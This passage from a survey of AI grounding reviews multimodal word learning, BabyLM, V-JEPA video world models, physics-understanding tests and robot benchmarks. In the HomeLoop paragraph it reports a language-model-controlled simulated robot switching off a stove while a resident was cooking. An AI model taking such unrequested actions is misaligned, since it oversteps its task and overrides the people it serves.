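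The shuffling shows that the pairing causes the learning, and that a network can learn a good deal even when most pairs are wrong. Poor pairing may therefore not be the only problem with the children's videos, which also contain shorter sentences and less varied scenes than a collection of web photographs. Children learn from this material, so it must contain enough information for a learner with their abilities. Lin and colleagues list cues that their models couldn't use, such as where people are looking or pointing, what they talked about a moment ago, and what happens when the child does something.

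These results look worse than those of *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, but the tests were different. The image network in that study had also already been trained on other pictures, whereas Lin and colleagues used no outside data for the networks they trained on BabyView.

### Whether sight improves what a model knows

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words, more than children hear by age 13. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes the year the organisers added a track for models that also learn from images. The organisers offered entrants 2.9 million images, with captions making up half the words, and tested the models on both language and images.

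Only three teams entered, with eight models, and none beat the organisers' baseline, so nobody won the track. The strongest entry averaged 61.3 on the language tests and 52.6 on the picture tests, against 65.2 and 54.5 for the baseline. The winning text-only model scored 75.7 on the language tests, but it also had a better design, so the comparison is not controlled. However, the organisers' best text-only baseline scored 64.8, almost the same as their baseline with images, so these results don't show that millions of pictures made up for replacing half the text with captions.

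Mueller and colleagues write that images might not help because a model can often rely on one kind of input and ignore the other, and because any speedup from images may disappear with longer training. Children who are blind from birth learn language largely without difficulty, so there was no strong reason to expect pictures to improve grammar, which makes up much of the language tests.

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, reports that in later years most entries with images still failed to beat the baselines, and that tuning a language model on captions sometimes made its language worse. She describes the track as abandoned. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), entrants may still use the dataset with images in the main track.

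Lin and colleagues tested their own models more directly, measuring the language part before and after it trained with pictures. With captioned photographs, the matching network's language score barely changed, from 76.2 to 76.4, while the captioning network's fell from 65.1 to 58.1. With children's videos, both networks' scores fell. There was essentially no benefit even on sentences about visible properties, where pictures should help most.

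### Pointing at a banana

Bylinina's experiment avoids the damage from captions by supplying pictures only once, before training starts. The paper's title refers to St Augustine, who wrote that he learned to speak by watching his elders point at things and name them. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that pointing can't be the basis of word learning, because the learner must already know which aspect of the scene is meant.

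A language model normally starts with a random list of numbers for each word and improves it by training on text. Bylinina took 563,000 labelled regions of images, such as the part of a photograph that shows a banana, and ran them through a network that had trained only on images. The average result for each word became its starting list. Only about 10% of the different words in the training text had pictures, but these were common words that made up 85% of the text. The rest of the training was the same as for the baseline, including the 9.9 million words of text and their order. This is close to an ideal experiment, because only the pictures differed and they came with no extra language. It also avoids Wittgenstein's objection, since the image collections had already marked which part of the scene each word was about.

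Bylinina trained nine such models, using three vocabulary sizes and three image networks, and compared each with a text-only baseline.

- Grammar didn't improve consistently, and neither did general knowledge of the world.
- Knowledge of what objects are like improved by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and in all nine models. For example, the model preferred a true statement about an object's properties to a false one more often.
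- In the version of that test with made-up words for new objects, the improvement was 3.65 points.
- A group of language tasks that involve further training also improved in all nine, by about 1.1 points, for reasons Bylinina didn't pursue.

She then built a larger test of visible properties. Each of its 7,416 items tests whether the model gives a higher probability to a sentence like "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". The model trained with pictures did better by 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points in three runs, and the gain was largest for colour.

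The results don't establish that seeing a cucumber taught the model about cucumbers, because words with pictures also occur more often. When Bylinina compared nouns of similar frequency, pairs with pictures gained 1.2 points and pairs without gained 1.0. To separate the effect of pictures from that of frequency, she generated artificial pictures for 1,155 rarer words, but they added nothing. This result is uninformative, because each generated scene contained about six of the target words, so many of them ended up with nearly the same starting list.

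By the end of training, each word's list bore little resemblance to its starting values, but the relations between words unexpectedly kept more of the pictures' influence. Using the same representational similarity analysis as the studies of human ratings, Bylinina found a correlation of 0.31 between the final arrangement of the words and the arrangement of their pictures, compared with 0.10 in the text-only model. Even words such as "the" and "every", which don't name things, became slightly easier to predict, though none of her tests showed any benefit from this.

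### Larger models and spoken words

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in much larger models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming fish, or whether your elbows are above your hips when your hands are behind your back. The test included no pictures. For each of four text-only models, they also tested a version that developers had trained further on images.

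| Text-only model | Score | With training on images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9% |

Adding images raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, while people scored 86%. The gain was about 2.7 points on questions about vision and about 1.4 on the other senses. By comparison, the 72-billion-parameter version of the instruction-tuned Qwen2, a text-only model, scored 14.5 points higher than the 7-billion version. A second test measured whether a model places a sensory word closer to its synonym than to its antonym (for example, "small" closer to "little" than to "big"). Models with images did no better on this test than their text-only counterparts, and BERT, a text-only model from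 2018, scored highest overall.

These pairs are less well matched than Bylinina's because the developers didn't build them as an experiment, and the versions with images also went through other training. That training may account for part of the 2.3 points, but it might also have hidden a benefit of sight. Tuning GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions, in text, raised its score on the rest from 58% to 79%, although similar tuning did little for the Qwen2 models. As with the human ratings of words, a model's score can depend on how well it uses what it has already learned.

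Sound has received less attention. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) compares a network trained on recorded speech with a version later trained on images and spoken captions. It also compares BERT with a version trained on captioned photographs. The researchers used existing models and tested all four without images.

Training with images made the speech network represent different recordings of the same word more similarly. It didn't bring words with similar meanings closer together, and in the later layers it moved synonyms slightly apart. The researchers also took 117 words in nine groups, such as vegetables, vehicles and emotions, and measured how tightly each group clustered, on a scale where higher is better and 1 is the maximum. Training with images raised the text model's best score for groups of concrete words from 0.52 to 0.62, but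 lowered the speech model's score for the same groups from 0.50 to 0.21.

Sauter and colleagues conclude that current methods improve the clustering of meanings only in a network that already represents meaning prominently, as a text model does. A speech network mostly represents what words sound like. To match the spoken phrase "a dog on a beach" to a photograph, it helps to recognise the word "dog" first, which would explain why word identity improved first. The study used small groups of words and only one pair of models of each kind, however, and another method of training speech networks might give a different result.

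### What small models can show about large ones

Bylinina's models trained on about ten million words, so her findings may not apply to a model trained on trillions. Results from small models could overstate or understate the effect of adding sight or sound to larger ones.

Small training experiments probably exaggerate how much pictures add to general knowledge. A small model's training text might include the word "cucumber" only a handful of times, so a picture can add something those sentences left out. A large model's training text mentions green cucumbers thousands of times. Mueller and colleagues report that the benefits of images can fade with more training, which fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues' results also fit, since the gain shrank from 3.4 points for the weakest text model to 1.6 for the strongest. But they compared only four pairs of models, from different developers,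 which is thin evidence for a trend.

Results from small models probably also understate how well a network can learn to link words with pictures. On Lin and colleagues' test, the captioning network scored 61.9% after training on their captioned photographs, while a released model from the same family, with a much larger language network and far more training data, scored 93.4%. A near-chance score on children's videos is therefore evidence that these methods need much more, and better matched, data than a child does, but not that large multimodal models can't connect words with pictures.

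The mechanism may carry over to full-sized models more easily than the scores. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding* also reports aggregate heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized multimodal model. The researchers didn't test the role of these heads by switching them off, because doing so systematically is difficult in a model that size. The model's image codes also come from CLIP, which learned from captions, so they already have some connection to language before the heads process them.

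The benefit of sight in these experiments is therefore fairly narrow. Models trained with images learn to connect names with pictured things, and a model trained on little text gets slightly better at judging what things look like. Images don't improve grammar, and they don't fix the errors on the questions Yang and colleagues' models did worst on, which involve mentally rotating a shape or working out the position of an arm. Text may already contain most of what captioned photographs could teach. Captioned photographs may also be the wrong kind of experience, because a photograph of a mug doesn't show what happens when you let go of it. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because none of the models could act on anything.

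Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, favour something like the second reading. They think multimodal models connected to robots could become a route to grounding, but only if the models receive continuous sensory data, have goals to pursue and keep learning in real environments. They also argue that multimodal models are kept from building a deep understanding because they usually train on huge collections in random order, whereas children build complicated ideas on simple ones.

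BabyLM partly tests the claim about order, because many entrants have tried *curriculum learning*, which arranges the training material from simple to complex or in some other deliberate order. It was the most popular approach in 2024, but it didn't help. Mueller and colleagues estimate that it lowered scores by 3.6 points, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. However, these curricula mostly rearranged sentences. No entrant had a model learn to grasp a cup before learning to talk about one, which is closer to what Farkaš and colleagues have in mind.

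## Models that learn how the world works from video

Unlike a captioned photograph, a video can show a mug falling and breaking. Researchers train world models on video so that AI systems can learn about such events by watching. These models predict how a scene will change, as people do. For example, people carrying a full cup of coffee across a room slow down because they expect it to spill if they hurry.

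One way to build a world model from video is to train a model to generate the next frames pixel by pixel, as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo do. Yann LeCun thinks this is the wrong target. Nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be after a gust of wind. A model scored on pixels is penalized for every misplaced leaf, and has to use capacity on leaves that it could have used to predict the path of a ball rolling past the tree. In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal representations instead of pixels and so can leave out unpredictable details.

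### Hiding part of a video

The best-documented large JEPA is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a billion-parameter network trained on video. Training repeats these steps.

1. Cut a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hide some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the positions of the hidden blocks and predicts their lists.
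4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. Its lists for the hidden blocks serve as the right answers.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

The error for a clip is

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the visible part, y is the whole clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, Ē is its copy and P is the predictor. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the right ones.

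Without the copy, the training program could adjust the right answers too, and the encoder could give every video the same list, so the predictor would never be wrong. The copy prevents this because its settings are a running average of the encoder's past settings, which changes slowly and which the program never adjusts to make the prediction easier.

V-JEPA 2 was trained without captions or labels on 22 million videos, totalling more than a million hours, and a million still images. Assran and colleagues then froze its encoder and trained a small classifier on the encoder's output to recognise what people do with objects in short clips, where a single frame often doesn't reveal the action. The classifier was right 77.3% of the time. The same method scored between 50% and 55% with three encoders trained on still images, so V-JEPA 2 had learned something about motion as well as appearance.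 Its training videos included clips from the same collection as the test, but not the test clips themselves.

Another test used kitchen video from a camera on the cook's head. One second before each action began, the system had to give its five best guesses for that action from 3,568 possibilities. The right action was among them 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

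### Planning by search

Internet video shows changes without recording which actions caused them. Assran and colleagues therefore left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement.

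It can then control an arm without further training. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper closed around a cup. The program uses the predictor to test 800 random movements and measures how far each predicted representation is from the photograph's. It then samples new movements close to the best ones, and does this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

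Suppose the representation were only two numbers, the gripper's distance along the table and its height, and the goal were (10, 5). A movement predicted to end at (4, 1) misses by 6 + 4 = 10, and one predicted to end at (7, 2) misses by 3 + 3 = 6, so the program ranks the second movement higher. The real representation of a frame has about 360,000 numbers, none of which was labelled as describing the gripper.

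The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. It always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and moved a cup in 80% and a box in 65%. Octo, which outputs movements directly without planning, succeeded in at most 15% of trials on each of those four tasks after training on the same recordings.

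Moving an object looks easier than grasping it only because the system had more help in the moving trials. A person supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and so had already done the high-level planning. The researchers also manually tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

V-JEPA 2 learns from the senses first and from language later, if at all, which is the order Harnad recommended. It has no words, so researchers have to connect it to a language model before it can answer questions about a video. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it has much in common with their imagined network that predicts recordings from brain implants. It learned only to predict what other people's recordings would show next, and the robot arm's successes and failures never change it.

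### Generating every frame instead

A video generator has advantages over a JEPA. People can watch its predictions and compare them with film of the real event, and they can describe the scene they want in words. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), generators put photorealism first, while video JEPAs aim for useful representations.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator that Nvidia trained on 20 million hours of footage. They tuned Cosmos on the robot recordings and, in one of the two laboratories, had it plan with the same kind of search and on the same graphics card as V-JEPA 2-AC.

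| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and move a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and move a box | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per movement | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The speed difference is convincing. At four minutes per movement, Cosmos takes more than an hour to pick up and move one object. The success rates are weaker evidence against generators, because Cosmos was so slow that it could try only a tenth as many movements, and because the people who adapted it had also built its rival. As far as they knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before.

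Realistic output is also poor evidence of what a generator has learned. If a prompt asks for a video of an apple falling from a tree, the apple may fall only because the prompt specified it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes this point and contrasts generators with older world models, which learned together with an agent that acted on their predictions.

### The successors

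In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that the error is measured on the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones. The new encoder represents the layout of a scene in finer detail, and the robot's success rate at grasping rose by 20 percentage points.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) built on that encoder. Its predictors had up to 8 billion parameters, against 300 million in V-JEPA 2-AC, and were trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, real and simulated. The system received one photograph, of the finished task, instead of three. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and moved one to a new place in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but RoboJEPA's model was not given the task in stages.

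Most of their work concerned whether larger models are predictably better. They fitted the curve

L = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

to the prediction error L of models with up to 2 billion parameters, where C is the amount of calculation used in training and the other letters are constants. The curve then predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters closely. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a fairly regular order as C grew. Models first learned to move the gripper to a position, then to do so while holding something, then to go round an obstacle, and only after about 10²² calculations to push an object towards a target.

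The constant E is the error that would remain however much computation went into training. Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are already close to it, given their data and method. Their estimate of E fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, which suggests that E depends on the training method. Making these models bigger is therefore unlikely to improve robots much without more data or better training.

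### How much data a child gets

LeCun's main argument for video is about quantity. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each:

20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun puts the flow along the optic nerves at about 2 megabytes a second:

57.6 million × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

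A small child has therefore taken in about twice as much data through the eyes as a language model takes in from a large share of everything people have written. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but halving the estimate for the optic nerve would make the totals about equal. A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure useful information. By this count, an hour of staring at a ceiling provides 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, while the sentence "stoves are hot" provides 14 bytes. Writers have already chosen what they thought worth recording. LeCun replies that the repetitiveness of video makes it good training material, since a system can learn by prediction only if one part of the data gives clues about another. That is a good reason to train on video, but it also means that the totals are a poor measure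 of how much there is to learn.

People born blind are a harder case for LeCun, because they acquire general intelligence without any of the visual data he counts. A defender could appeal to their other senses and their bodies, but the 115-terabyte figure covers only sight, so it would no longer support the argument.

The claim can also be checked against V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. If the amount of visual experience mattered most, the model should know at least as much about objects as a four-year-old does. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was trained on small, edited clips chosen by other people, while a child can drop a spoon again to see whether it still falls. But video from a child's own viewpoint doesn't seem to be enough either. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) reports that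 Su and colleagues (2025) trained models on video from cameras on children's heads and got limited results on IntPhys 2, a test of physical understanding.

### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Infants look longer at events that break the rules of physics, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, so psychologists use looking time to study what infants expect. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for models. Its 1,416 videos, made with a video-game engine, test four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

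The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and either continues straight or changes course, with or without a brick obstacle in its way. The ball should continue straight when the path is clear and change course when bricks block it, and the other two videos are impossible. A model that always rates one movement as more likely, regardless of the bricks, will therefore be right half the time.

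For models that predict, the researchers measured "surprise" as prediction error, and counted an answer as right if the impossible video in a pair had the larger error. They asked chatbots that accept video whether each clip was plausible. Three people also rated each clip, and the majority view counted as the human answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| | Older test, IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
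| People | not reported | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| V-JEPA, its predecessor | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot | 56.4% | 55.6% |

If anything, the scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On the hardest videos, which the researchers held back from the main set, people got 92.4% right and V-JEPA 2 got 56.4%.

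The older V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% is the most informative result, because both tests involve the same kind of rule. The older videos show simple scenes with few variations. In IntPhys 2, the settings look real, the camera often moves, and objects stay out of sight for longer. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is the problem, since these models process only a short stretch of video at a time and may lose track of an object before it reappears. A model that loses track of a ball would fail the test even if it had learned that balls can't vanish. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also did badly when the camera stayed still. The test predates the strongest chatbots of 2026, so it doesn't show how well current ones would do.

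### Comparing generated film with real experiments

Physics-IQ compares generated videos with footage of real events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets, each from three angles. A model receives a description and either the opening of a film or the last frame of that opening, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where things move, when and how much, and on how closely the pixels match the footage. Motamed and colleagues found that the models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

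The test has no human baseline, because people can't produce film from imagination. Instead, the researchers filmed every experiment twice and scored models relative to how well the two takes match. Two takes of falling dominoes never match exactly, and no model can be expected to match the first take better than the second does. If the moving regions in the two takes overlap by 0.8 and those in the generated video overlap with the first take by 0.4, the model gets half marks for that part of the score.

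Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found problems in more than half of the test's samples. Some descriptions left out facts that even a person would need to predict the outcome, and a few were wrong. In other clips, movement unrelated to the experiment counted towards the score. The researchers corrected these faults, rewrote every prompt to suit each model and gave every experiment equal weight. About 4 of the 15 possible pairs among six generators then swapped places in the ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.46). Models may well have trouble with physics, but small differences between their scores on the original test mean little.

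### Familiar scenes and transferable laws

A model can predict well either by continuing patterns similar to those it has seen or by using a rule that also holds in conditions it has never met. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move around the Sun but don't apply to a stone thrown on Earth, while Newton's law of gravity covers both. Kepler's and Newton's laws give nearly the same predictions for the planets, so even excellent predictions of their motion can't show which one somebody is using.

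*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws by training them only on simulated films of simple shapes that moved and collided according to known equations. The models were nearly perfect on new films with speeds and sizes in the range they had trained on, and they got better at new combinations of familiar elements as the researchers added data. Outside the training range they failed, and making the models or the data bigger didn't help. They copied the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. Colour, which has no bearing on how the shapes move, counted most in determining which example was similar, followed by size, speed and shape.

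Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put the question to a model trained on the orbits of planets, which it predicted very accurately. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where the m's are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues gave the model a small amount of data on a new task, such as predicting the force itself, and looked at how it filled in the rest. A model that had worked out Newton's law while learning orbits should extend the new data in accordance with it. This one didn't. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical one.

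Vafa and colleagues tested whether what the model had learned was useful for a related task, and they report that models which do better on their test also do better when developers adapt them to such tasks. A defender of such models could object that nothing in their training rewarded finding the force, and that plenty of people catch balls without being able to state a law. Many people even get the physics wrong. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues found that many students expected a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving. But the test didn't require the model to state a law, and people's 96% on IntPhys 2 shows that they carry everyday rules about solid objects from one scene to another, though they may not know Newton's law.

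A November 2026 result shows how far V-JEPA 2 is from such a rule. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
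| Gap | impossible | possible |

If V-JEPA 2's prediction error measured physical impossibility, it would be larger for a ball that stopped in mid-air over a gap and for a ball that fell through a platform. On average, the error was larger for the ball that stopped in both cases. The gap result alone looks like an understanding of gravity, but with the platform, the error was larger for a ball landing normally than for one passing through solid matter. Using one cut-off for all the clips, the researchers correctly sorted 80.7% of the gap clips but only 27.1% of the platform clips, and every normal landing was classified as impossible.

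The error may be large whenever something stops suddenly. Other changes unrelated to physics also affected it. In realistic videos of collisions, repeating one frame for the whole clip tended to raise the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2, and shifting all the colours lowered it.

The network also contains information that its error doesn't show. Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal representations, and it told possible from impossible IntPhys 2 events 57.9% of the time on new scenes. The same method scored 49.2% with a network trained to fill in missing pixels, and 50.0% with simple statistics of colour and movement. So V-JEPA 2 has learned a little about what can happen, and more than the network that predicts pixels, although the two differ in more than what they predict.

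More training on relevant material helps somewhat. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on 2,048 pairs of possible and impossible videos from a different collection, and V-JEPA scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Further training on video of physical processes raised the score to 55.6%, and adding measurements of those processes over time raised it to 57.8%.

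## Robots, driverless cars and software agents

A robot that misjudges a mug can break it, and a car that misjudges a lorry can hit it, whereas a video model's wrong prediction has no effect outside the computer. People who doubt that text or film can ground a system often accept that acting could, so results from systems that act are important evidence of progress on grounding.

### From camera images to movements

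Many of the newest robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually build one in three steps.

1. They start with a model that has already trained on text and captioned pictures from the web. It can recognise a mug in a photograph and answer questions about mugs.
2. They add a smaller network that outputs movements.
3. They train the combination on demonstrations, most of which come from people steering a robot by remote control. Each one pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the t-shirt", with the person's movements. The training program adjusts the model until it produces similar movements.

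Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, makes some of the best-known models of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company built π0.7 from one of Google's open language models, which has 4 billion parameters, and added an 860-million-parameter network for movement. In training, π0.7 also received descriptions of the individual steps, labels for how good and how fast each demonstration was, and pictures of what the next stage should look like. The labels let the company train on slow and failed attempts too. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* reports that the data also included videos of people and runs in which robots worked on their own.

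In use, these models plan in short bursts. *RoboInF* (2026) describes one set-up for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The model receives the current images and 14 numbers that describe the joints and grippers of two arms. It predicts the next 40 movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in four steps. The robot makes 20 of those movements before the model receives new images. If a mug slips during the third movement, the robot makes 17 more before the model can respond.

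Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a robot's actions contribute to reference only if the results of those actions shape the model. Training on successful demonstrations mostly rewards the model for copying a person. Training on labelled failures comes closer to meeting this condition, because the label depends on what happened to the T-shirt.

### Success rates on shared tests

Companies usually choose their own tasks and criteria for success. Clubic points out that no common method existed for checking π0.7's results independently. Several groups have therefore set up shared tests.

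In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities each arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. They then recorded which one had done better. A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking gives each model a strength θ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A lead of 1 means that evaluators prefer the stronger model about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty. They collected 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven models, and the evaluators also scored the other five models on every task, for 4,284 runs in all. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to the ranking from all the runs than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was.

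A version of Physical Intelligence's π0 performed best. Sergey Levine co-founded the company and co-authored RoboArena, so the blinding matters. Blinding doesn't solve every problem, though. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams later volunteered as evaluators and often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. The organisers now mark models with few comparisons.

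*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task. A non-profit foundation runs the test without commercial funding. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. It stacked bowls six times out of ten but never managed to hang up mugs or insert a charger. Experienced people controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the robots' hands were good enough for all 18 tasks.

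The uncertainty in a success rate p from n trials is roughly

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

which gives about 5 percentage points for π0.5. The runner-up managed 7.2%, so even its gap to π0.5 could be luck. NVIDIA calculates that a success rate near 90% still has an uncertainty of 2 points after 1,030 trials, and says that most published tests of robots run too few trials to compare two models.

Scores also depend heavily on the test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is another evaluation on real robots, run by the company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face. On its 30-task test, a version of the model DM0 succeeded 37% of the time and the Qwen team's own model 45%, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). In RoboDojo, DM0 failed all 180 of its trials. Models can also change rank between tests. π0.5 beat GR00T N1.7 in RoboDojo, but in *LM-X* (2026), with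 seven tasks and 20 trials each, GR00T succeeded 50.7% of the time and π0.5 36.4%. The developers of LM-X ran that test, and their own model came first with 73.5%.

### New homes and new tasks

A household robot has to work in homes that were not in its training data. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published a test of this in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's claim that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished task counted. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. If Figure tested both models in the same way, that difference is better evidence than the 56%, which depends on how the company chose the homes and tasks.

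Simulations suggest that robots controlled by language models do much worse in a new home. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a language model, Gemma 4, directed a simulated robot through household tasks, first in one main house and then in ten others. The study tested 174 combinations of home and task that a hand-written program could complete. Gemma passed 42.0% of them, but would have passed 60.3% if it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main house. It also did things it was not supposed to. For example, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the study tested for this.

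Changing the surroundings of a familiar task also lowers robots' performance. When Chen and colleagues varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects in RoboDojo's simulated tests, the model with the best overall result fell from a score of 21.98 to 1.57 out of 100 on the affected tasks. On tasks with open-ended instructions, the best of 30 models succeeded 1.67% of the time, compared with 79.75% for people steering the simulated robot. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when the instructions were vague. *X2Real* (2026) concludes that tests resembling the training conditions can considerably overestimate how well a robot will do elsewhere.

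Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 can combine skills to do new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% without guidance and 95% when a person guided the robot through the steps. The Decoder questions how new the task was, because the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and placing a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is too large and varied to say with certainty which tasks are new.

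### Matching words to objects

A robot can fail because it can't move well enough or because it chooses the wrong target. Some tests leave out the second problem. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), for example, tested a robot on unfamiliar objects and scenes, but a person marked where the robot should make contact.

Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, tried to separate the two. They tested π0.5 on 30 tabletop tasks, with five trials each, and then ran the same tasks with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in charge of the robot. Claude could look at the scene, choose a short step such as "put the red cup on the plate", and pass it to either π0.5 or a separate grasping program, TiPToP. A sensor in the gripper and a camera on the wrist then checked the result, and Claude could have the robot try again. Galanti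 and colleagues did no extra training.

| Kind of task | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Conditional logic | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from errors | 10% | 0% | 90% |
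| Long memory | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All 30 tasks | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

In one of the world-knowledge tasks, the robot had to pick up something that goes in ratatouille from a table that held an aubergine, a doll, glue, a cup and a computer mouse. When π0.5 received the instructions directly, it made almost the same movement whether it was asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup. Its 95% score on simple tasks is weak evidence that it had connected names to things, because the table in those tasks held only the object and the container.

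Galanti and colleagues attribute the improvement to the language model's reasoning, but the table suggests that this was only part of the cause. TiPToP alone did well on world knowledge and conditional logic. It uses Google's Gemini Robotics-ER to find objects, so it already had a model that could match descriptions to objects in a picture. The language model helped most on tasks where the robot had to notice a problem and change its plan. Galanti and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and every trial took place on a tabletop.

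The result still matters for grounding because the combined system used knowledge of what goes in ratatouille, which probably came largely from text, to pick the right vegetable off a real table. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the system is limited to the set of movements it can call on, and that calls to a large model make the robot slow.

### Driverless cars

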